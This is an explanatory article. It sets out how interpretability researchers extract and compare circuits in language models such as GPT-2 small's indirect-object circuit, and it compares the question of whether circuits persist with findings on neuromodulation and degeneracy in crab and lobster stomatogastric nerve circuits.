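# Do circuits found on narrow prompts persist when a language model is deployed?

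## What a circuit is and how it is extracted from a set of prompts

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This computation is determined by millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out by reverse engineering the network. Much of the field looks for circuits. A circuit is a small set of the model's internal parts, and the connections between them, that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a given set of prompts.

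Researchers usually find a circuit on a few hundred or a few thousand short sentences built from templates. A deployed model has often been trained further and receives very different text. Whether the circuit is still at work in deployment is an empirical question, and it needs careful wording because the way researchers extract a circuit determines what would count as finding it again.

### The transformer as a graph

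Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier token (its attention pattern) and brings over a transformed copy of the information at those positions. MLP blocks process each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

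Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the picture that circuit researchers now use. Each token position has a running total, the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back. Leaving aside normalisation and bias terms, the final state is a plain sum:

final vector = token embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

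Since nothing overwrites the stream, a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote. The model can therefore be described as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small piece of this graph that connects the input to the output.

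Researchers choose nodes partly for convenience. In the models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), dividing the network into attention heads and MLP blocks gives between 234 and 1,188 components, while dividing it into single MLP neurons gives between 229,376 and 350,208. Neither division is obviously right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that individual neurons and heads both respond to several unrelated things, so the network's functional parts may not match the components its designers defined. Most circuit studies still use heads and MLP blocks.

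### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

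A simple procedure solves the task, and Wang and colleagues argued that the circuit implements it:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The search started at the output and worked backwards. It used path patching, which replaces a head's output with the value it takes on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes through the graph. This isolates the effect of one head on another. The three heads that most strongly favor the right answer are called Name Mover Heads. At the last word, they attend to earlier names and copy whichever name they attend to. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) shift the Name Movers' attention away from both occurrences of "John" and onto "Mary".

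The S-Inhibition Heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate Token Heads are active at the second "John" and attend to the first. Induction Heads also detect the repetition, but they rely on Previous Token Heads, which record at the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it. The Induction Heads, active at the second "John", use this record to attend to that word. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the model's confidence in the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads usually contribute little unless the Name Movers are removed, in which case they take over the copying.

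In total, the circuit has 26 attention heads of seven types. When Wang and colleagues removed all the other heads, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They left the MLP blocks in place throughout, so the circuit describes only the attention heads, even though the model cannot do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed. The circuit is also incomplete. If it were complete, it would perform about as well as the whole model after the same heads were removed from both. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they chose the heads at random, but a search for damaging choices found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference.

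IOI still became the field's standard test case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls it the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature and validates six discovery algorithms against the list of attention heads published in 2022.

### Extraction, step by step

Those algorithms automate what Wang and colleagues did by hand. The researcher usually starts with a task that has a right and a wrong answer, which can be read off the next token. The researcher then writes the discovery prompts, the curated prompts on which the search will run, and pairs each with a corrupted version that has the same form but calls for a different answer or no particular answer. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely.

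The choice of twin largely defines the task, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the twin swaps one name for a random one, the search finds a circuit for preferring the indirect object to a random name, which is different from a circuit for producing the indirect object. The search can only pick up what differs between the two runs. Both IOI sentences call for a name at the end, so the machinery that establishes that a name is due behaves the same in both, and the search misses it. The search also misses the machinery that handles any instructions or formatting a prompt shares with its twin.

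The next step is to score the edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference method, activation patching, as three passes through the model. The first runs the clean prompt and stores every component's activity, the second does the same for the corrupted version, and the third repeats one of these runs with a single component's activity swapped in from the other. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and restoring a clean value in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. For example, if the clean logit difference is 3.8 and it drops to 3.1 when one edge carries its corrupted value, that edge gets a score of 0.7.

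Activation patching needs a separate run for every edge, and GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the model's loss, here the negative of the logit difference, changes as some internal quantity changes. EAP multiplies it by the size of the change that corruption would cause:

EAP score = (z′ − z) · g

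Here z and z′ are the sending component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss at the receiving component's input on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield a score for every edge. However, g only describes how the loss changes near the clean prompt. If the loss is flat there, the edge scores zero even when corrupting it would substantially increase the loss.

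EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, repairs this with integrated gradients. It runs the model on a series of blends between the corrupted and the clean prompt, mixing their embeddings in equal steps, and averages the gradients:

EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Suppose z′ − z is −2 for an edge, and the gradients at five blends are −1.0, −0.8, −0.4, −0.1 and, at the clean prompt, 0. EAP uses only the clean-prompt gradient, so it scores the edge 0. EAP-IG averages the gradients to −0.46 and scores the edge 0.92, a substantial estimated rise in loss. Five blends were enough in practice. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat EAP's across six tasks in GPT-2 small. On IOI, scored by logit difference, however, both methods levelled off near 60% of the model's performance, while true activation patching passed 80%. EAP-IG has nonetheless become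 a common baseline, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares teams that mostly built on it.

These steps give each edge a score on each prompt. The usual method then averages each edge's scores over the discovery prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this assumes every prompt is an instance of the same computation. If the model handles half the prompts one way and half another way, the method can't detect this or return two circuits. An edge that scores 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest averages to zero and is dropped. An edge that matters on only half the prompts stays in the circuit with half its score, alongside edges that the model uses only on the other half.

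Rai and colleagues tested this by deliberately mixing two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for arithmetic failed on a task about which object is in which box (faithfulness −0.17, on a scale where 1 matches the full model), and the circuit for boxes did little better on arithmetic (0.12). A single circuit extracted from a half-and-half mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the two separate circuits on their own tasks. The mixture therefore could not be detected from the score. This test does not establish whether a single task can hide such mixtures, but *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt separately and finds several distinct clusters within IOI.

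After averaging the scores, the researcher keeps the top edges. Hanna and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, so that every head included has a path to the output. They rank edges by absolute score to keep components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers. Researchers must judge how many edges to keep. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1–2% of the graph and at least 85% of the model's performance, while other studies accept 80%.

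### Faithfulness and overlap

To check the result, the researcher runs the model on clean prompts while ablating everything outside the circuit. Ablation means removing a part's contribution, and there are several ways to do it: set the contribution to zero, set it to an average, or set it to its value on the corrupted twin. Zero is the crudest, because later components may rely on a typical level of activity, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. Faithfulness is then the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers:

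faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is the performance measure, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues report a logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit that reaches 3.20 has a faithfulness of (3.20 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or 0.84. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers can outperform the full model. Since the aim is to describe the model, a score of 1.3 is as inaccurate as a score of 0.7.

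Comparing two circuits calls for a different number. The usual one is the Jaccard index:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have 10 edges each and share 6, they have 14 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The index can also be computed for components, and it matters which one a paper reports because the two values can differ a lot. In Hanna and colleagues' comparison, circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small share at least a quarter of their components, but their edge overlap is often between 0.05 and 0.15.

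### A graph for a single prompt

Attribution graphs, a newer method from Anthropic, explain one output on one prompt, with no averaging. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks. It is built from features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. On its own, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model matched that model's top prediction about half the time. For a given prompt, they add back the replacement's errors and freeze the attention patterns, so that the outputs match exactly and every remaining effect of one feature on another is linear. Active features, input tokens and error terms become nodes. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. Because attention is frozen, the graphs don't show why a head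 attends to a particular token. If a model predicts "Sally" after "Aunt" because "Aunt Sally" came earlier, the graph shows only that "Sally" was in the text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover attention. Generalising across prompts is harder. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so two graphs for what looks like one behaviour may have few nodes in common.

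### Four things "the circuit persists" can mean

Suppose a researcher has a circuit from one set of prompts and looks for it on another set, or in the same model after its weights have changed. "The circuit persists" could then describe four findings:

- The same components matter. A second extraction and a Jaccard index over components will test this.
- The same connections matter. The test is the same, with edges in place of components.
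- Each component does the job it did before. Overlap cannot show this; someone has to examine what each head attends to, what it writes, and what later heads do with it.
- The old circuit stays faithful. The researcher runs it on the new prompts and measures how much of the model's performance it recovers there, which is its transfer.

A circuit fully persists, doing the same work in the same way, only if its components keep the same roles and the circuit remains faithful. Studies often measure only one of the four properties, and any one can hold while another fails.

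A circuit can keep the same components while the connections between them change. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extracted new IOI circuits from prompts that mention Mary two or three times. Every head of the original circuit reappeared, but the edge overlap was 92% for two mentions and 85% for three.

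A component can also remain while its function changes. Researchers first knew Induction Heads for continuing repeated sequences. After A B … A, such a head raises the probability of B. In the IOI circuit, these heads follow the same attention rule, but later heads use their output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. The Backup Name Movers are a clearer example of changing function, since what they do depends on which other heads are working. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because different heads took over the copying, a change not visible from the output alone.

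Two circuits can both be faithful on the same task and share few edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits with little overlap. They found one with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289 that share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each picks the right name every time when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. A circuit can also contain most of a known circuit's components and still be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues report that the smallest EAP circuit to include 90% of the components in the 2022 IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. Edge overlap counts all edges equally, although a few, such as the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, often matter far more than the rest. Overlap is also symmetrical, while one task's circuit may work better on a second task than the second task's circuit works on the first.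 Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems") with one for naming the country a capital belongs to, and found a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 0.61 of the model's performance on the country task, but the country circuit recovered only 0.2 on the category task.

The hardest failure to spot is one in which a circuit's heads all seem to behave as before, but the full model no longer behaves like the circuit. Nainani and colleagues ran the original IOI circuit, unaltered, on the prompts that mention Mary three times. Inside the isolated circuit, most heads attended almost exactly as they had on ordinary IOI prompts. The circuit reached near-perfect accuracy and a logit difference of 3.17, compared with 1.23 for the full model. Their faithfulness score, the ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's,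 was about 2.6. The circuit no longer described the model, because it performed the task far better than the model did.

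## How chemical modulators change what a fixed nerve circuit does

Neuroscientists faced a related problem decades before language models existed. They had mapped every connection in a small nerve circuit but still could not tell from the map what the circuit would do. The circuit's wiring stays fixed from one minute to the next, as a model's weights do from one prompt to the next, but its output depends on the chemicals that reach it. In this process, called neuromodulation, chemical signals change how neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) behave without changing which neurons are connected.

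### About thirty neurons and two rhythms

The circuit sits in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which pumps and filters food, runs continuously and repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm, which chews the food, starts only when neurons in other ganglia trigger it. Each gastric mill cycle takes 6 to 10 seconds, according to *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*.

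Biologists favour this ganglion partly because they can recognise each type of neuron in every animal, so results from different laboratories concern the same cells. *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* reports that the circuits also keep running in a dish of saline much as they do in the living animal. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University who has long studied the ganglion, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020) that she knows what this circuit is for and can measure whether it is working, which is not true of most parts of the brain.

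Researchers had a wiring diagram for the pyloric rhythm by 1980. *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks* (Harris-Warrick, 1989) describes a network of 14 neurons of six types, with two kinds of connection. The chemical synapses are all inhibitory, so a rise in the sending neuron's voltage pushes the receiving neuron's voltage down. Electrical couplings let current flow directly between two cells, so their voltages tend to rise and fall together.

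In a keynote address, *Variability, Homeostasis and Compensation in Rhythmic Motor Networks*, Marder explains how these parts make a rhythm with three phases. The anterior burster neuron (AB) oscillates, firing a burst of spikes and then falling silent. The pyloric dilator neurons (PD) are electrically coupled to AB and burst with it. Together they inhibit the lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and the pyloric neurons (PY), so these can't fire until the burst ends. LP recovers first, then PY, and then AB starts the next cycle.

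Marder calls this a first approximation and says it took a long time to reach. She told her audience of network scientists that none of them could have predicted the rhythm from the diagram, because the diagram leaves out the strength and timing of the synapses and the electrical properties of each cell. Early computer models support her claim. Harris-Warrick notes that they could not account for the pattern, even though they had the right connections, and that they treated each neuron as a simple switch that fires above a threshold.

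### How a modulator acts

Modulators change the missing properties. Harris-Warrick and a colleague blocked the ganglion's inputs from the rest of the nervous system. The pyloric rhythm usually stopped, and the neurons either went silent or fired steadily. The researchers then bathed the ganglion in dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. Each brought back a rhythm. Although the connections stayed the same, the three rhythms differed in speed, in which neurons took part, in how strongly they fired and in what order.

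A neuron's voltage depends on ion channels, proteins in the cell's membrane that let charged atoms such as sodium, potassium and calcium through. Each kind of channel opens over its own range of voltages and at its own speed. Marder estimates that a neuron has 6 to 18 different currents through these channels. The balance of these currents determines whether the cell stays silent, fires single spikes or fires in bursts.

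A modulator shifts that balance through a chain of events inside the cell:

1. The modulator binds to a receptor on the neuron.
2. The receptor activates a G-protein, a molecule that relays signals within the cell.
3. The G-protein sets off reactions that attach phosphate groups to certain ion channels. In an example Marder gives, this happens about 200 milliseconds later.
4. The altered channels pass more or less current than before, so the neuron responds differently to the same input.

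Normally, a brief pulse of current slightly raises the voltage of the DG (dorsal gastric) neuron and produces no spikes. After researchers stimulated a sensory neuron that releases serotonin, the same pulse set off a prolonged burst of spikes. Harris-Warrick reports a more extreme change in AB, which doesn't oscillate when cut off from all its inputs. Each of the three substances makes the isolated neuron burst, but they act through different currents, so it bursts at different speeds. Since AB is the main pacemaker, these differences largely explain why the three restored rhythms differ in tempo.

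A modulator can affect different types of neuron differently, so its effect on one does not predict its effect on another. Harris-Warrick's group isolated each type of pyloric neuron, by killing its neighbours or blocking its synapses with drugs, and applied dopamine. One type began to burst, two fell silent and the rest fired steadily.

Modulators can also change synapses by altering how much transmitter the sending neuron releases or how strongly the receiving neuron responds. Dopamine and octopamine eliminate some of the ganglion's synapses and strengthen others. They can also reverse a connection's sign. The PD neurons inhibit a neuron called IC through a weak chemical synapse, but they also have a weak electrical coupling to it, which has the opposite effect. Dopamine weakens the chemical synapse, so the electrical coupling dominates and IC's voltage rises with PD's. Octopamine strengthens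 the chemical synapse, so IC's voltage falls when PD's rises, though a wiring diagram would show the same two connections in both cases.

A neuron that doesn't respond to a modulator can still change the modulator's effect on the circuit. Proctolin, a neuropeptide (a short protein fragment that acts as a signal), makes one pyloric neuron oscillate. Three other neurons coupled to it don't respond to proctolin, but they drain current from the oscillating cell and slow the whole rhythm.

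Most of these results come from adding a substance to the bath, which exposes every neuron to it at once. Blitz (2023), in *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons*, cautions that a circuit may respond differently when a neuron releases the same substance, partly because modulatory neurons commonly release more than one transmitter.

### A neuron that joins a second network

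Modulation can also change which networks a neuron belongs to. In *Neuronal Switching between Single- and Dual-Network Activity* (2021), Fahoum and Blitz studied the lateral posterior gastric (LPG) neuron in the dissected stomatogastric nervous system of the crab *Cancer borealis*. LPG is strongly electrically coupled to the pyloric pacemaker and normally bursts only with the pyloric rhythm. When they stimulated MCN5, a modulatory neuron whose cell body lies in another ganglion, LPG kept its fast pyloric bursts and added long, slow ones in time with the gastric mill rhythm.

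MCN5 releases a neuropeptide, Gly¹-SIFamide, but adding the peptide to the bath reproduced the switch only in part, because the peptide excites LP, which inhibits LPG. Fahoum and Blitz found that MCN5 also releases glutamate, which inhibits LP and so keeps it from inhibiting LPG. They therefore mimicked MCN5 by applying the peptide and killing LP by filling the cell with dye and shining light on it.

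To find the source of each rhythm, the experimenters silenced the pyloric pacemaker by injecting current into the two PD neurons. LPG's fast bursts stopped, but its slow ones continued. The slow bursts also continued when they removed input from the gastric mill neurons, and when they removed both inputs together. LPG was following the pyloric rhythm through its electrical coupling, but the peptide had changed LPG's own currents so that it could generate the slow rhythm alone. In the invertebrate cases biologists had worked out earlier, by contrast, a modulator switched a neuron between networks by altering its synapses, and the neuron then passively followed its new network.

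LPG has a modest effect on its second network. In *Switching Neuron Contributions to Second Network Activity*, Fahoum and Blitz killed both LPG neurons and applied the peptide again. The gastric mill rhythm continued in all ten preparations, and the remaining gastric mill neurons were about as well coordinated as before. They were all in step in 31% of cycles, compared with 35% when LPG was intact, a difference within chance. However, two of them, LG and DG, fired at a lower rate. Checking only whether the rhythm continued would have missed this effect.

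Of the two networks, only the second influenced LPG's slow bursts in return. Silencing LG shortened these bursts and the interval between them. Changing the speed of the pyloric rhythm did not affect how often the slow bursts came (a correlation of 0.02), even though LPG was still bursting in time with that rhythm too. An accurate map would have to assign LPG to both networks in this chemical state but to only one in the ordinary state.

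### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Generalizing from work of this kind, Marder argued in the 2012 review *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* that a connectome, a complete map of the connections in a nervous system, supplies only "a minimal structure", and that the chemical environment determines which functional circuits form on it. Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the nematode worm *C. elegans*, reached the same conclusion in another 2012 review, *Beyond the connectome*, arguing that each map encodes several circuits, some active at a given moment and others latent.

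Even a complete list of connections would be compatible with several patterns of activity, so more careful mapping cannot show which one is occurring. The wiring does limit which patterns are possible. Harris-Warrick calls it necessary but not sufficient for understanding the output, and compares such networks to libraries of components from which modulatory inputs select.

Bargmann's own example comes from *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and was the first animal to have its nervous system completely mapped. The worm backs away from the odour of octanol. *Allocating structure to function* (Anderson and Finlay, 2014) quotes her account of how hunger changes this response. In a well-fed worm, a pair of sensory neurons called ASH handles almost all of the avoidance. After an hour without food, ASH shares this role with two other types of neuron, AWB and ADL. An experimenter who tested only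 well-fed worms would correctly identify the circuit they use, but it would be incomplete for the same worms after an hour without food.

Serotonin or its chemical precursor gives motor neurons in the spinal cords of turtles and cats the same capacity for prolonged firing that the crustacean DG neuron acquires. Some people who built network models argued that small animals are a special case, because they have so few neurons that each has to do several jobs, whereas a vertebrate brain could have simple neurons with the complexity in their connections. Harris-Warrick replied that no data supported this. The serotonin result is good evidence that vertebrate neurons can be modified in the same way as crustacean ones, but weaker evidence that whole vertebrate circuits reorganise as thoroughly as the crab's, since nobody can yet follow every cell in a vertebrate circuit.

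Part of the missing information can be mapped. A team including Beets, Vértes and Schafer has drafted a second connectome for *C. elegans*, which maps neuropeptide signals that travel outside synapses. The team combined data on each neuron's location and gene expression with biochemical tests of which peptides activate which receptors. The resulting network is densely connected and shows the routes by which one neuron could modulate another, but researchers must separately measure which peptides are present at a particular moment.

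### Several modulators at once

A living crab's ganglion receives a changing mixture of modulators. More than 100 nerve fibres reach it from other ganglia, and Marder counts some thirty neuromodulators. Experiments that apply modulators one at a time, rather than in a mixture, encourage the view that they are a source of variety.

Modulators with overlapping targets can have effects that are hard to tell apart. *Modulation by neuropeptides with overlapping targets results in functional overlap* (2024) compared three neuropeptides in the crab's pyloric circuit, after removing the modulators naturally present. All three activate the same current, but proctolin acts on all four neuron types in the circuit's core, while CCAP and RPCH both act on the same two. None of the three restored the rhythm's original speed, but all restored the relative timing of the neurons. Across animals, the rhythm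 under proctolin was statistically distinguishable from those under CCAP and RPCH, which could not be told apart. Machine-learning classifiers had only moderate success at identifying the peptide from the rhythm. The three substances in Harris-Warrick's experiments had produced clearly different rhythms, but each drove the pacemaker through a different ionic mechanism. How much the output changes when one modulator replaces another therefore depends on whether the two share targets.

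Overlap of this kind may make circuits more consistent. The sizes of the currents in a given neuron vary a good deal from crab to crab, yet the rhythms are similar. Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, proposed that modulators help keep them similar. Each peptide acts only on neurons that carry its receptor. If several peptides activate the same current through different receptors, a mixture should activate that current more evenly across the circuit and more consistently from one animal to another.

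They tested the idea in the pyloric circuit with different combinations and concentrations of three neuropeptides, measuring the rhythm's speed, the timing of each neuron and the number and rate of spikes in each burst. At 30 nanomolar, several peptides together made the output vary less between animals. The combinations had no such effect at 1 nanomolar, which is barely enough to produce a response, or at 1 micromolar, which saturates it. An experiment that used only saturating concentrations would therefore have missed the effect.

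The source of this consistency is less clear. In an earlier study, *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output* (2022), Schneider and other colleagues found that saturating doses of neuropeptides made the responses of a single neuron, LP, more alike across animals. In the 2024 experiments, combining peptides did not make an isolated neuron's responses more uniform, so the researchers suggest that the effect on the rhythm may arise from interactions among neurons in the network.

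Variation between animals also makes it harder to switch a circuit reliably from one pattern to another. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, simulated a four-legged walker whose model neurons, based on those of the stomatogastric ganglion, differed up to fivefold in the strength of their currents. Applying the same fixed adjustment to every neuron is unreliable because neurons that behave alike can have different currents and so react differently to the same change. They instead used a controller that adjusted each neuron according to its present state. It switched 200 different networks from a gallop to a trot without changing any connections. The wiring still had to allow for both gaits. A version with one controlling neuron for each gait, instead of the two in the successful design,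 produced no stable gait.

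## Different nerve circuits that produce the same rhythm

A modulator can make the same wiring produce several rhythms. Circuits that work differently can also produce rhythms so similar that researchers cannot tell them apart from recordings of their normal activity. Biologists call this degeneracy.

### Degeneracy and redundancy

In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined degeneracy in biology as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for example, several different three-letter DNA sequences specify the same amino acid. Redundancy is the duplication of identical parts. A house with two identical gas boilers has redundant heating, while a house with one gas boiler and one wood stove has degenerate heating. Either the boiler or the stove can keep the rooms at 20 °C, so you can't tell from a thermometer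 which one is running. But if the gas supply fails, the first house loses its heating, while the second can still use its stove. *Networked buffering* (2010) likewise distinguishes degenerate parts from redundant ones by the fact that degenerate parts respond alike under some conditions but not all.

A nerve circuit can be degenerate in two ways. Two animals may produce the same rhythm with the same circuit, even though the strengths of its currents and synapses differ between them. The best-studied example is the pyloric rhythm of crabs and lobsters. One set of neurons may also generate the same rhythm by different mechanisms, and the best-studied example of this is the gastric mill rhythm.

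### Twenty million model circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely the pyloric circuit has to be tuned. Their computer model has three neurons, one for the pacemaker group (AB and PD), one for LP and one for all the PY neurons, with seven inhibitory synapses between them. Each synapse could take five or six strengths, from 0 (no connection) to 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of conductance), which is strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed while the input lasts. They also chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different balances of ion currents. This gives 135,000 synapse settings (5⁴ × 6³) and 150 combinations of neurons (5 × 5 × 6), and they simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

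About 20% of the circuits (4,047,375) fired in the order of the pyloric rhythm. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They accepted a circuit only if 15 measures of its rhythm, including the period, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

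These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses covered the whole range from 0 to 100 nS, so each was absent from some realistic circuits and at full strength in others. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits and is also weak in living animals.

Defining "the same rhythm" even more narrowly made surprisingly little difference to how much the circuits varied. Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and for each one collected all the others that came within 10% of it on every measure. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits. Within each group, most synapses still varied in strength over the full range, but only certain pacemakers appeared, because the pacemaker largely sets the period.

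Still, almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test. Most synapses can have nearly any strength, but only if the rest of the circuit compensates. Prinz and colleagues also found circuits with identical synapses but different neurons that produced very different rhythms.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models could show whether real animals vary this much. Measurements from crabs support at least the general point that different circuits can produce a similar rhythm. Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, found considerable differences between individual crabs in the strength of synapses and the activity of ion-channel genes. The timing of each burst within the cycle was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05 of a cycle.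 Some of the underlying variation correlated with features of the rhythm, so real crabs compensate for it well but not perfectly.

### Disturbing circuits that look alike

A difference between two neurons can stay hidden when their total current is the same. Suppose each neuron needs 10 units of a current to fire normally. In one animal, channel X supplies 8 units and channel Y supplies 2. In another, the amounts are reversed, and the two neurons behave alike. A drug that blocks half of X leaves the first neuron with 6 units and the second with 9, so they behave differently. If the drug blocks half of both channels, each neuron has 5 units and they still match. A disturbance reveals the difference only if it affects the two channels by different proportions.

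Real pyloric circuits behave much as this example suggests. They keep working through the disturbances a crab normally meets but "crash" at extreme temperatures, and Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, note that they crash differently in different animals. Animals also differ in how they respond to extreme pH. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly and differentially to extreme extracellular pH* (2018) reports that a rhythm like that of the gastric mill appeared in 10 of 15 dissected preparations at pH 8.8 or above, and in 4 of 15 at pH 6.1 or below.

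Such differences are hard to trace to their cause in a whole ganglion, so researchers have built simpler circuits from living neurons with a technique called the dynamic clamp. A computer continuously measures a neuron's voltage, calculates the current that an artificial synapse or ion channel would pass, and injects that current into the neuron.

Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2009), in *Reliable neuromodulation from circuits with variable underlying structure*, used the dynamic clamp, which adds computer-simulated currents to living neurons, to connect pairs of gastric mill (GM) neurons from crabs. They gave the two neurons inhibitory synapses onto each other and an H current, which helps an inhibited neuron recover. When the synapses and H current have suitable strengths, the neurons fire in alternation. They tried many combinations of strengths, then added either serotonin or the drug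 oxotremorine. Both substances widened the range of strengths that gave alternating bursts and, on average, made the rhythm faster, though it slowed in some circuits. The average response was consistent, but it did not reliably predict how a particular circuit would respond. Grashow and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why a medicine that works in most patients can have an unusual effect in a few.

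*Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation* (Morozova, Newstein and colleagues, 2022) compares two known mechanisms in the same arrangement. Each neuron inhibits its partner when its own voltage is above a threshold. In a "release" circuit, the active neuron's voltage falls below the threshold, and the partner, no longer inhibited, begins to fire. In an "escape" circuit, the silent neuron's voltage rises above the threshold despite the inhibition, and the neuron then shuts off its active partner. The experimenters could switch a pair from one mechanism to the other by moving the threshold.

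At some settings, the two kinds of circuit did not differ significantly in measures such as frequency and the number of spikes per burst. But neurons in escape circuits were active for 19.5% of each cycle on average, compared with 42.4% in release circuits. Morozova and colleagues still judged it practically impossible to identify an unknown circuit's mechanism from its normal spiking.

Warming affected the two kinds of circuit differently. When the temperature rose from 10 °C to 20 °C, a change *Cancer borealis* also experiences in the wild, 9 of 15 release circuits stopped oscillating, while escape circuits made of two similar neurons continued at almost the same frequency. In this experiment, temperature affected the neurons but not the artificial currents. When Morozova and colleagues made the artificial currents grow larger and faster with warming, both kinds of circuit kept oscillating,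 but the escape circuits sped up sharply and the release circuits did not. Checking only whether the rhythm survived would not have revealed this difference in speed.

Release circuits tolerated wide changes in the strengths of the synapses and the H current, whereas escape circuits needed the two strengths to be closely matched. However, neither mechanism is more robust in general.

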